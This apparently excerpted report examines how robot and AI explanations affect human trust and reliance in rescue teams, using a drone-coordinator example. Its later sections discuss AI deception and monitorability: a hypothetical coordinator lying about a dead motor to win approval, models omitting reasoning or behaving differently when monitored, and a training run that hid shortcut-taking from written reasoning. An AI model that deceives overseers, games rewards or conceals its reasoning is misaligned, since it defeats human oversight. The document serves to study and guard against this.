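Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result, even though the person deciding could not have known the result. Some of the effect here may be outcome bias, but some may be good sense, because people who had heard the explanation learned both that the mission had failed and that the robot's reason was partly false. The robot had said that the river had dried up, but according to the on-screen message, it had not dried up fully and quicksand had formed.

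A bad outcome and a faulty reason are different kinds of failure, and a leader should respond to them differently. Suppose the coordinator sends B because of a real headwind and a real mast, and a bird then strikes B. The decision was still right, and the leader has little reason to trust the coordinator less. If the headwind turns out to be a sensor fault, the leader has good reason to trust the coordinator less, even if B arrives safely. The experiment can't show whether people make this distinction, because every failure came with a faulty reason and every success with a correct one. Participants still rated a robot whose reason had just proved wrong higher than one that had given no reason, which is not obviously a good result.

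Outcomes had a large effect in other work too. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), average trust rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after a robot made a successful delivery and looked glad, then fell to 57.0 after a failure. In a second task, gathering information, average trust was 74.2 after success and 54.1 after failure. The robot apologised after failing, which made people feel better about the interaction but only partly restored their belief in its reliability.

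Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues partly based their expectation on an earlier experiment in which people made an omelette with a robot, and preferred an expressive robot that made mistakes to a more efficient one. They suggest their result differed because a dropped egg only causes a delay, whereas their robot's failure ended the mission. Rescue work is closer to the second case. They also suggest people might put more weight on the reasoning if they could question the robot, which their participants could not.

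### Which reasons limit the damage

Lyons, Hamdan and Vo (2023), in *Explanations and trust*, compared different explanations for the same surprise. They showed 148 people online videos of a search and rescue robot that first followed its planned path and later departed from it. The robot and its human partner held a debriefing after each search, and the researchers varied the robot's explanation in the second debriefing across four conditions.

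Trust fell after the departure, as did ratings of ability, benevolence and integrity. Explanations limited the fall best when they gave the reason for the departure by referring to the robot's awareness of its surroundings, as in "A has a headwind and a mast in its way" rather than "I recalculated the assignment."

*When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites a related result by Bai and Chen from a navigation task in which a robot deviated from a person's directions. Trust recovered best when the robot attributed the deviation to something external, and worst when it cited a lapse of integrity. Together, these results favour explanations about the world over explanations about the machine. They also tempt designers to have robots cite external causes even when these are false, because people will probably respond well to them anyway.

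Lyons, Hamdan and Vo also found that participants assigned more of the responsibility to the robot and less to the human after the unexpected behaviour. If people instinctively blame the machine for surprises, a leader may feel less accountable for the actions that most need a person to be accountable for them.

### A robot that refused to help

In the experiment by Webb and colleagues, a timely explanation did not prevent the initial loss of trust. The 38 participants each played a firefighting game for about 20 minutes with a robot partner. They could put out some fires alone but needed the robot for others. Halfway through, the robot did not come when called because it was helping someone leave the building, which the player could not see. It told half the players only "I'm busy." It told the others that it couldn't come yet because it first had to help someone evacuate. In both versions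 it came 30 seconds later, and the rest of the game was the same.

The game asked players at intervals how much they trusted the robot, from 1 to 10.

| Moment | "I'm busy" | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Before the refusal | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| At the refusal | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| End of the game | 6.21 | 7.89 |

Trust fell sharply in both groups, by 3.9 points with the curt message and 3.2 with the explanation. By the end, players who had heard the explanation had regained 98% of their lost trust, and the others about half. Webb and colleagues suggest that people react emotionally to being refused and only later weigh the reason. The robot's return to cooperating presumably helped too, since trust then rose in both groups. An explanation may work partly by letting people treat the refusal as an exception.

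A longer questionnaire, given before and after the game, offers less support for the idea that explanation preserves trust. Average scores fell from 70.6 to 64.2 with the curt message and from 72.2 to 66.4 with the explanation. Webb and colleagues emphasise that only the first fall was statistically significant, but the two falls are almost the same size (6.4 and 5.8 points), so this measure shows hardly any benefit from explaining. However, ratings on two items, the robot's integrity and whether it acted as part of the team, rose among players who heard the explanation and fell among those who got the curt message.

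The comparison was also between a good reason and a bad one, because "I'm busy" is still a reason, though a rather rude one. A robot that said only that it would come in 30 seconds might have done nearly as well as the one that explained.

### Errors and deliberate choices

Sending B was a deliberate choice. Much of the research on repairing trust deals with errors, and people may respond differently to the two.

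Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, directly compared violations caused by a partner's error with those caused by its deliberate choice. Forty-four students each carried out two virtual scouting missions behind a partner who could detect explosives. The partner was a robot for half of the students and a human soldier for the rest. In each mission, an explosive went off harmlessly a few metres ahead of the participant, who rated the partner before hearing its explanation. In one mission, the partner admitted giving bad advice and said, "My sensor was too weak to detect the explosive." In the other, it said it had knowingly advised the quickest route because they were losing time. Both explanations acknowledged that the participant had been in danger.

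Ratings on a five-point scale started at about 4 in both missions. The table shows how they changed when participants heard the explanation.

| Rating of the partner | Explained as an error | Explained as a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | 2.4 → 3.0 | 2.4 → 2.8 |
| Benevolence | 3.1 → 3.8 | 3.2 → 2.7 |
| Integrity | 3.0 → 3.8 | 3.1 → 3.2 |

The choice made the partner seem more capable, but less concerned for the participant than the explosion alone had. Participants also liked that partner less, but they were not significantly less willing to take it on another mission. The error repaired all three ratings, including ability, even though the partner had just admitted to having a sensor that could miss the next explosive too. Some participants apparently blamed the sensor rather than the partner, even when the partner was a robot with the sensor built in.

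The pattern was the same for human and robot partners. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues had expected a difference, because earlier studies by Hidalgo and others concluded that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their results. Participants in this study seemed to judge both by their intentions. But both partners were characters on a screen, and participants could not speak to either, so the difference between human and robot may not have felt very real.

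Besides giving different causes, the two explanations differed in whether they admitted fault. The error version included the words "I failed", which makes it close to an apology, while the choice version did not admit fault. Every participant heard one of the explanations, so the experiment can't show how far the ratings would have recovered with time alone. The finding that benevolence ratings dropped is more secure, because time alone is unlikely to have made the partner seem less caring in one mission and more caring in the other.

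The people who heard about the choice had good reason to lower their rating, because they learned the important fact that their partner put speed ahead of their safety. A designer who judged explanations by trust ratings alone would always pick the sensor excuse, but the lower ratings don't justify having software describe its choices as errors.

An experiment on teams of people and AI similarly found that explanations increased trust when the AI teammate explained why it had disobeyed an order, but reduced trust when it explained why it had lied. A truthful explanation reveals the reason for an action, so it can only be as reassuring as that reason. If it lowers the leader's trust, it may still have worked as intended.

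In the drone example, the coordinator's choice serves the leader's own goal, so the explanation reveals nothing unwelcome. This would change if the coordinator sent the faster drone to a different casualty because that person was more likely to survive. The facts about wind and smoke would be irrelevant, and the leader would learn for the first time how the coordinator ranks lives. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues think timing accounted for some of the lost trust in their experiment, because the partner revealed its priorities only halfway through the mission, after the explosion. They suggest stating priorities beforehand and testing whether deliberate choices then reduce trust less. In Gillespie's design, the leader sets the priorities, so they should not come as a surprise.

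### Why some explanations prevented the loss and others only repaired it

Much of the apparent conflict between the results of the four main experiments on when an explanation helps comes from differences in their designs.

| Experiment | Immediate cost of the surprise | When the reason came | Effect of a good explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues | None | As the robot turned | Trust did not fall |
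| Lyons, Hamdan and Vo | None, participants watched videos | In a debriefing afterwards | Trust fell less |
| Webb and colleagues | No help with a fire for 30 seconds | With the refusal | Trust fell, then recovered almost fully |
| Kox, Hennekens and colleagues | An explosion nearby | After the explosion and a first rating | Trust partly recovered after an error |

In the last experiment, participants gave their low ratings before they heard an explanation. The explanation came too late to prevent the fall in trust, so the researchers could only detect whether it repaired trust.

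The contrast between the dried-up river and the refused request is harder to explain, because in both cases the robot gave its reason at once and the person couldn't check it at the time. But the robot at the river was still working for its partner and promised to save time, while the firefighting robot had turned down a direct request and left its partner with a fire. The questions differed too. Webb and colleagues asked players for a single number at the moment of refusal, when annoyance was probably highest. An 11-item questionnaire about competence and honesty may be less sensitive to annoyance.

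If this reading is right, sending B is more like the detour at the river. The leader expected A but hadn't ordered it, and the reason for sending B is an earlier arrival, so explaining this at launch could prevent most of the loss of trust. If the leader had ordered A and the coordinator had refused, the leader's trust would probably fall whatever the message said. The explanation would still be worth giving for its effect over the following minutes. No experiment has separately varied how much harm the surprise does and when the explanation is given, so this is a guess.

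### Ratings without decisions

All four experiments share some weaknesses. The researchers scripted the surprises, and each participant saw only one or two. Participants worked with a single partner, never with a coordinator that chose among several machines. They spent only minutes with that partner, and many were students with nothing at stake.

A rescue leader might see several surprising assignments in one shift. Webb and colleagues cite work by Esterwood and Robert in which a robot repeatedly let people down and then tried an apology, a denial, a promise or an explanation. None of these fully restored trust. Trust may recover better when the surprises turn out to be justified, since each good outcome should make the next explanation more believable, but only a longer experiment could show this.

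The most serious gap is that participants had nothing to decide. Those walking to the river with the robot had to stay close to it wherever it went, and those following a partner past explosives had to stay close to the partner. Players in the fire game could not put out the larger fires without the robot. No participant could send the robot back to the bridge, whereas a leader can recall B. The experiments therefore show what people thought of a surprising action they could not overrule, but not whether they would have allowed it.

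Ratings do not reliably predict such decisions. In Kap's rescue experiment, described earlier, the group that reported more trust followed the robots' advice less often. Harbers and colleagues found that explanations did not change completion times.

*Towards Human–Robot Teaming* (Chiou, Demir and colleagues, 2021) came closer to measuring what matters to a rescue team. Participants followed a robot's video feed from a partly collapsed building in the game Minecraft and marked victims and structural changes on a paper map. They believed the robot was autonomous, but a trained researcher controlled it. When the robot departed from the plan, for example by skipping rooms it had already searched, it explained without being asked, explained only if asked, or never explained. The researchers scored the share of victims that teams dealt with correctly and the accuracy of the map.

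Teams did best on both measures with a moderate level of explanation and a robot that offered information without being asked. In pilot tests, most participants never asked the robot for an explanation, so the researchers added a version with training to encourage questions. The training led to more conversation than automatic explanations did, but not to better results. This is a good reason for the coordinator to send its one-line message without waiting for a busy leader to ask. But the robot in this experiment never made mistakes, so trusting it was always right.

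Researchers can also measure trust by what people do. Rosenthal and Carter (2021) gave some supervisors an explanation of how a robot would behave before it started, then observed how willing they were to work on their own task while it ran. The explanation helped counteract the effect of seeing a new robot in an unfamiliar setting. A leader who stops watching B to talk to an ambulance crew shows trust in a way that a questionnaire can't capture, though a leader who has run out of time looks the same to an observer.

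*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants decide, at the start of each trial, whether to let a robot deliver medicines by itself or to steer it by remote control. The robot succeeds in 75% of the deliveries it makes by itself. After a failure, it gives a short explanation, a long explanation, an apology with a promise, or a denial. The participants' next choice shows how the message affected their trust.

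That experiment deals with failures, but it would be easy to adapt for the drone team. The coordinator would send the unexpected drone, with or without explaining why, and the leader would have a few seconds to recall it. The share of launches that leaders allowed would measure acceptance directly. The researchers would also need to make some of the coordinator's choices bad, because otherwise a leader who would accept even the wrong drone would count as a success.

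## Testing whether people accept only the actions that deserve it

A drone team can formally meet Gillespie's requirement without achieving its purpose. This happens when the leader reads and understands an explanation, finds the action reasonable and lets it stand, but would have done the same if the action had been a mistake.

Researchers say that people over-rely on a machine when they accept its incorrect advice, and under-rely on it when they reject its correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adds that people who follow every suggestion of an accurate system may perform well but are merely complying. To rely on the system appropriately, they have to tell good advice from bad and act on the difference. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), however, some studies measure only whether a person and a machine together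 do better than the person alone.

### Explanations and wrong advice

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with experience of buying or assessing used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable or too high. Participants received a language model's advice on each of 16 cars. The researchers chose the pool of cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time, as judged by three car experts who hadn't seen the advice. Half the participants also read an explanation of the advice. Separately, half saw the model's assessments based on the photographs alone and on the specifications alone.

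| What participants saw | Accepted correct advice | Accepted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 69.9% | 60.0% |
| Explanation | 74.6% | 62.3% |
| Overall verdict only | 69.8% | 58.1% |
| Separate verdicts as well | 74.7% | 64.2% |

Explanations made people more willing to accept correct advice, which raised the share of correct decisions, but did not measurably help them reject wrong advice. People accepted significantly more wrong advice when they saw the separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications. They seem to have treated agreement between the verdicts as proof that the advice was correct, although the advice was no more accurate when the verdicts agreed. When the verdicts disagreed, people decided much as they would have without them.

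With both additions, people decided correctly 66.9% of the time, up from 61.8% with neither. But someone who accepted all the advice without reading it would have scored 75%. The additions raised accuracy mostly by bringing people closer to accepting everything.

The study's participants saw the advice before giving their only answer, so some of those who "accepted" it may already have held the same opinion. Any study that copies this design would have the same limitation. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that researchers can't infer reliance when a person and a machine agree from the start.

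The National Academies committee cites research in which explanations risked causing over-reliance even when they gave people no meaningful new information.

A machine's manner can have a similar effect. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025) had 80 students search for cubes outdoors with a robotic dog controlled by a hidden researcher. The dog either found useful cubes or mostly failed, and it either followed the students and reacted to their finds or kept its distance. The students then solved nine puzzles after seeing the dog's recommended answers, five of which were wrong. Students whose dog had been attentive but incompetent followed the wrong recommendations about as often as those whose dog had been competent. Students whose dog had been both incompetent and distant followed them less often, though that difference was borderline significant.

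The dog never explained its actions, yet some students excused its failures in the search because they had missed cubes themselves. People might likewise excuse a coordinator that reports promptly and politely, whatever its messages contain.

### When checking is cheap

Explanations can also reduce over-reliance. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking a machine's answer against the benefit of getting it right. In five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. How much they over-relied on the AI depended on the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard to solve alone and the explanation made the answer much easier to check.

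On this view, a leader who doesn't check may be behaving sensibly. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the wind sensor is broken. If it is, A would arrive in 6 minutes and B in 7, so sending B wastes one minute. The expected loss from not checking is 5% of a minute, or 3 seconds. That is about enough time to justify glancing at a live picture of the windsock, but not telephoning a weather station.

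More recent work also supports explanations that lead people to evidence. Mishra and colleagues cite research suggesting that reliance depends more on whether people can verify a claim than on whether they get an explanation. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who made more use of the evidence reported relying less on the AI, while those who made more use of its explanations reported relying on it more. These correlations are fairly small, and people may have turned to the evidence because they were already sceptical.

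People don't always check a claim, even when checking is easy. In the vehicle experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues, participants could have found the software's errors by comparing its chart with the map, but they mostly didn't. Leaders may be more likely to use the windsock picture because it sits next to the claim it tests and requires no arithmetic, but the only way to find out is to break the sensor in a trial and see what they do.

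### A test with 100 surprising actions

Suppose a rescue organisation tests its drone team in a simulator. Before each launch, the leader records which drone they expect the coordinator to send. The leader then has a few seconds to recall the drone or let it go. The test counts only launches where the coordinator chose a different drone, so every accepted action is one the leader would not have chosen.

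A panel with all the facts decides which actions are reasonable, judging each by the situation at launch, not by how the flight ended. Of 100 surprising actions, 80 are reasonable. The other 20 are not, for example because a sensor was broken or because the leader needed to keep B for a second casualty.

| | Without explanations | With explanations | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable actions accepted | 40 of 80 (50%) | 72 of 80 (90%) | 80 of 80 (100%) |
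| Unreasonable actions accepted | 4 of 20 (20%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 20 of 20 (100%) |
| Gap between the two rates | 30 points | 30 points | 0 points |
| Correct decisions | 56 | 80 | 80 |

A decision is correct if a leader accepts a reasonable action or rejects an unreasonable one. Explanations raise the number of correct decisions from 56 to 80, but leaders would also make 80 correct decisions by accepting every action. The number of unreasonable actions that leaders accept triples, and the gap between the acceptance rates for reasonable and unreasonable actions is still 30 percentage points. Leaders become more willing to accept unexpected actions, but by this measure they are no better at telling which ones are reasonable.

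Other measures give more favorable results. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate good judgement from a general willingness to say yes, and its score, *d*′, rises here from 0.84 to 1.03. A developer could pick whichever measure makes the system look better, so it is safer to set a limit on each acceptance rate.

The limits should depend on how much harm each mistake does. Recalling B after a minute and sending A delays help by 3 minutes. Suppose a wrongly accepted action delays help by 30 minutes on average, because a few such actions end with a lost drone.

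| Time lost per 100 surprising actions | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rejections, 3 min each | 40 × 3 = 120 min | 8 × 3 = 24 min |
| Wrong acceptances, 30 min each | 4 × 30 = 120 min | 12 × 30 = 360 min |
| Total | 240 min | 384 min |

Given the time lost to each kind of error, the explanations make the team worse off even though leaders decide correctly more often. They prevent 32 wrong rejections, saving 96 minutes, but cause 8 wrong acceptances. They would save time overall only if each wrong acceptance wasted less than 12 minutes.

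Now suppose the organisation will tolerate 60 minutes lost to each kind of mistake, which would halve the original total. The limits are then

minimum acceptance of reasonable actions = 1 − 60 / (80 × 3) = 75%,

maximum acceptance of unreasonable actions = 60 / (20 × 30) = 10%.

The team passes only if it meets both limits. With explanations, it meets the first, at 90%, but badly fails the second, at 60%. Without explanations, it fails both, so removing them would not make it pass. A single limit on total time would be simpler, but it would let minutes saved on good launches offset lost drones.

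Twenty unreasonable actions are too few for this test. Even if leaders rejected all 20, the true rate of wrong acceptances could be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 10% takes at least 29 unreasonable actions with no wrong acceptances, or 46 with one. These figures assume independent decisions, so a test in which each leader makes many decisions needs more unreasonable actions.

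The organisation can include extra bad actions without distorting the calculation, because it calculates the acceptance rates for good and bad actions separately. However, the extra bad actions may change how leaders behave. A leader who has just seen five bad launches will examine the next launch closely, whereas a leader on a real shift may not have seen a bad one for months. Long sessions with a few bad actions scattered through them would be more realistic, but much more expensive.

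A useful addition would be a group of leaders who get a message with no reason in it, such as "B going instead of A. Assignment optimised." If their acceptance rates rise as much as those of leaders who are told about the headwind and the mast, something other than the facts is persuading people.

### Explanations that mislead

A team could pass this test with false explanations. The robot at the riverbed gave a reason that turned out to be partly wrong, apparently by mistake, but developers could also design software to mislead people.

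*(When) Can AI Bots Lie?* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2019) observes that software that models a person's beliefs can also use that model to manipulate them. This can happen even in a cooperative team, without malice or any mistake about what the person wants, when a false belief would lead to a better result for everyone. The paper presents such cases to people as a thought experiment and compares them with the dilemmas doctors face about what to tell patients.

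The drone example shows how easily this could happen. Suppose a designer dropped model reconciliation's rule against false updates and asked only for the shortest explanation that would still hold up whatever the leader learned later. The coordinator could falsely report that A has a dead motor. That single claim would make B look better no matter what the leader discovered about wind, masts and smoke. The shortest true explanation that does this needs two facts, so the search would return the lie. For any bad plan, it could find a false explanation that works equally well.

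A true explanation can also mislead. Suppose the leader already knows about the headwind and expects B, which really is faster, but a fault makes the coordinator send A. If the coordinator mentions only the smoke, the leader will estimate 6 minutes for A and 7 for B, and will wrongly approve A. Requiring a monotonic explanation would rule out this explanation, because A would no longer look best once the leader learned about the mast.

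I doubt that a helpful lie is ever worth telling in a drone team, even though it might get B to the casualty two minutes sooner when the leader has no time to read two facts. A leader who wrongly believes A has a dead motor won't send it to the next casualty, and an inquiry that traces the decision to the leader will find that they approved it on a false basis. Once the leader discovers one lie, they will also doubt every later explanation.

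### Whether a language model's stated reasons are its real ones

The coordinator can build its explanation from the same calculation that chose the drone. A language model instead writes its reasons as text, which may leave out what determined the decision. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers use this text to monitor them.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests new models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

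AISI measured how difficult a problem models can solve without writing down any working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use, so these findings show that a model's written reasoning could omit the basis of a decision, but not that it usually does.

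OpenAI's study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) examined the same two abilities and concluded that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. It describes both abilities as imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example of how training can separate a model's stated reasons from its behaviour. The report covers the same model as *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts (scoring well without doing the task properly) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

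| During the training run | Change |
|---|---|
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Words about shortcuts in its written reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Share of shortcuts it did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46 for every 100 shortcuts at the start, yet anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was going away. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the report's comparison with a similar run in which the training process could not see the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions in the first one.

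A drone team could make the same mistake by rewarding software for explanations that leaders accept. If leaders recall a drone whenever the message mentions a doubtful sensor, the software will learn to stop mentioning doubtful sensors. Training on acceptance rates is therefore dangerous, though they are still useful for testing explanations.

### Checking the account against other evidence

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, its outputs and other available evidence. An explanation is only one of those outputs, and the organisation running the test can compare it with the others.

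| The coordinator's claim | Independent evidence | What the evidence can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| A has a headwind | Windsock camera, drift of another drone in flight | The wind elsewhere on A's route |
| A has a mast in its way | Survey map, recent photograph | Whether the mast is still there, if both are old |
| B will take 7 minutes | B's recorded flight time | How long A would have taken |
| B was the best permitted option | The recorded options, predictions and authority checks | Options the coordinator never generated |
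| The headwind and the mast decided it | The same decision, repeated without them | What happens if the software varies from run to run |

The last check tests the stated reason. Engineers give the coordinator the readings it had at launch, with one fact removed, and let it choose again. Without the smoke, B would need 5 minutes and A would still need 9, so the coordinator should send B as before. Without the headwind, A would need 6 minutes and B would need 7, so it should switch to A. Removing the mast should have the same result. If the coordinator sends B every time, something other than the headwind and the mast determined the choice.

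This works well for a fixed calculation. A language model may answer differently each time, so engineers would have to repeat the decision many times and compare how often each drone goes. Even then, the result may not carry over to real rescues. 凤凰网 reports that AISI also found that models sometimes perform differently when someone is monitoring them.

The records also have to be independent of the coordinator. If the coordinator writes its own log after the event, the log can't independently confirm its explanation, so the control station should save the records itself as the coordinator makes each decision. Even an accurate record can show a headwind that doesn't exist if the sensor is broken, so at least one check has to use a different instrument.

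During a rescue, the leader will probably have time to check only the windsock. The organisation can rerun the surprising decisions after the shift, and should include those that turned out well. Suppose a fault makes the coordinator always send the drone with the fuller battery, which happened to be B. Sending B was still the right choice, and the headwind and the mast were real, but the coordinator didn't choose B because of them. The next time it gives the leader a reason like that, it may have sent the wrong drone.
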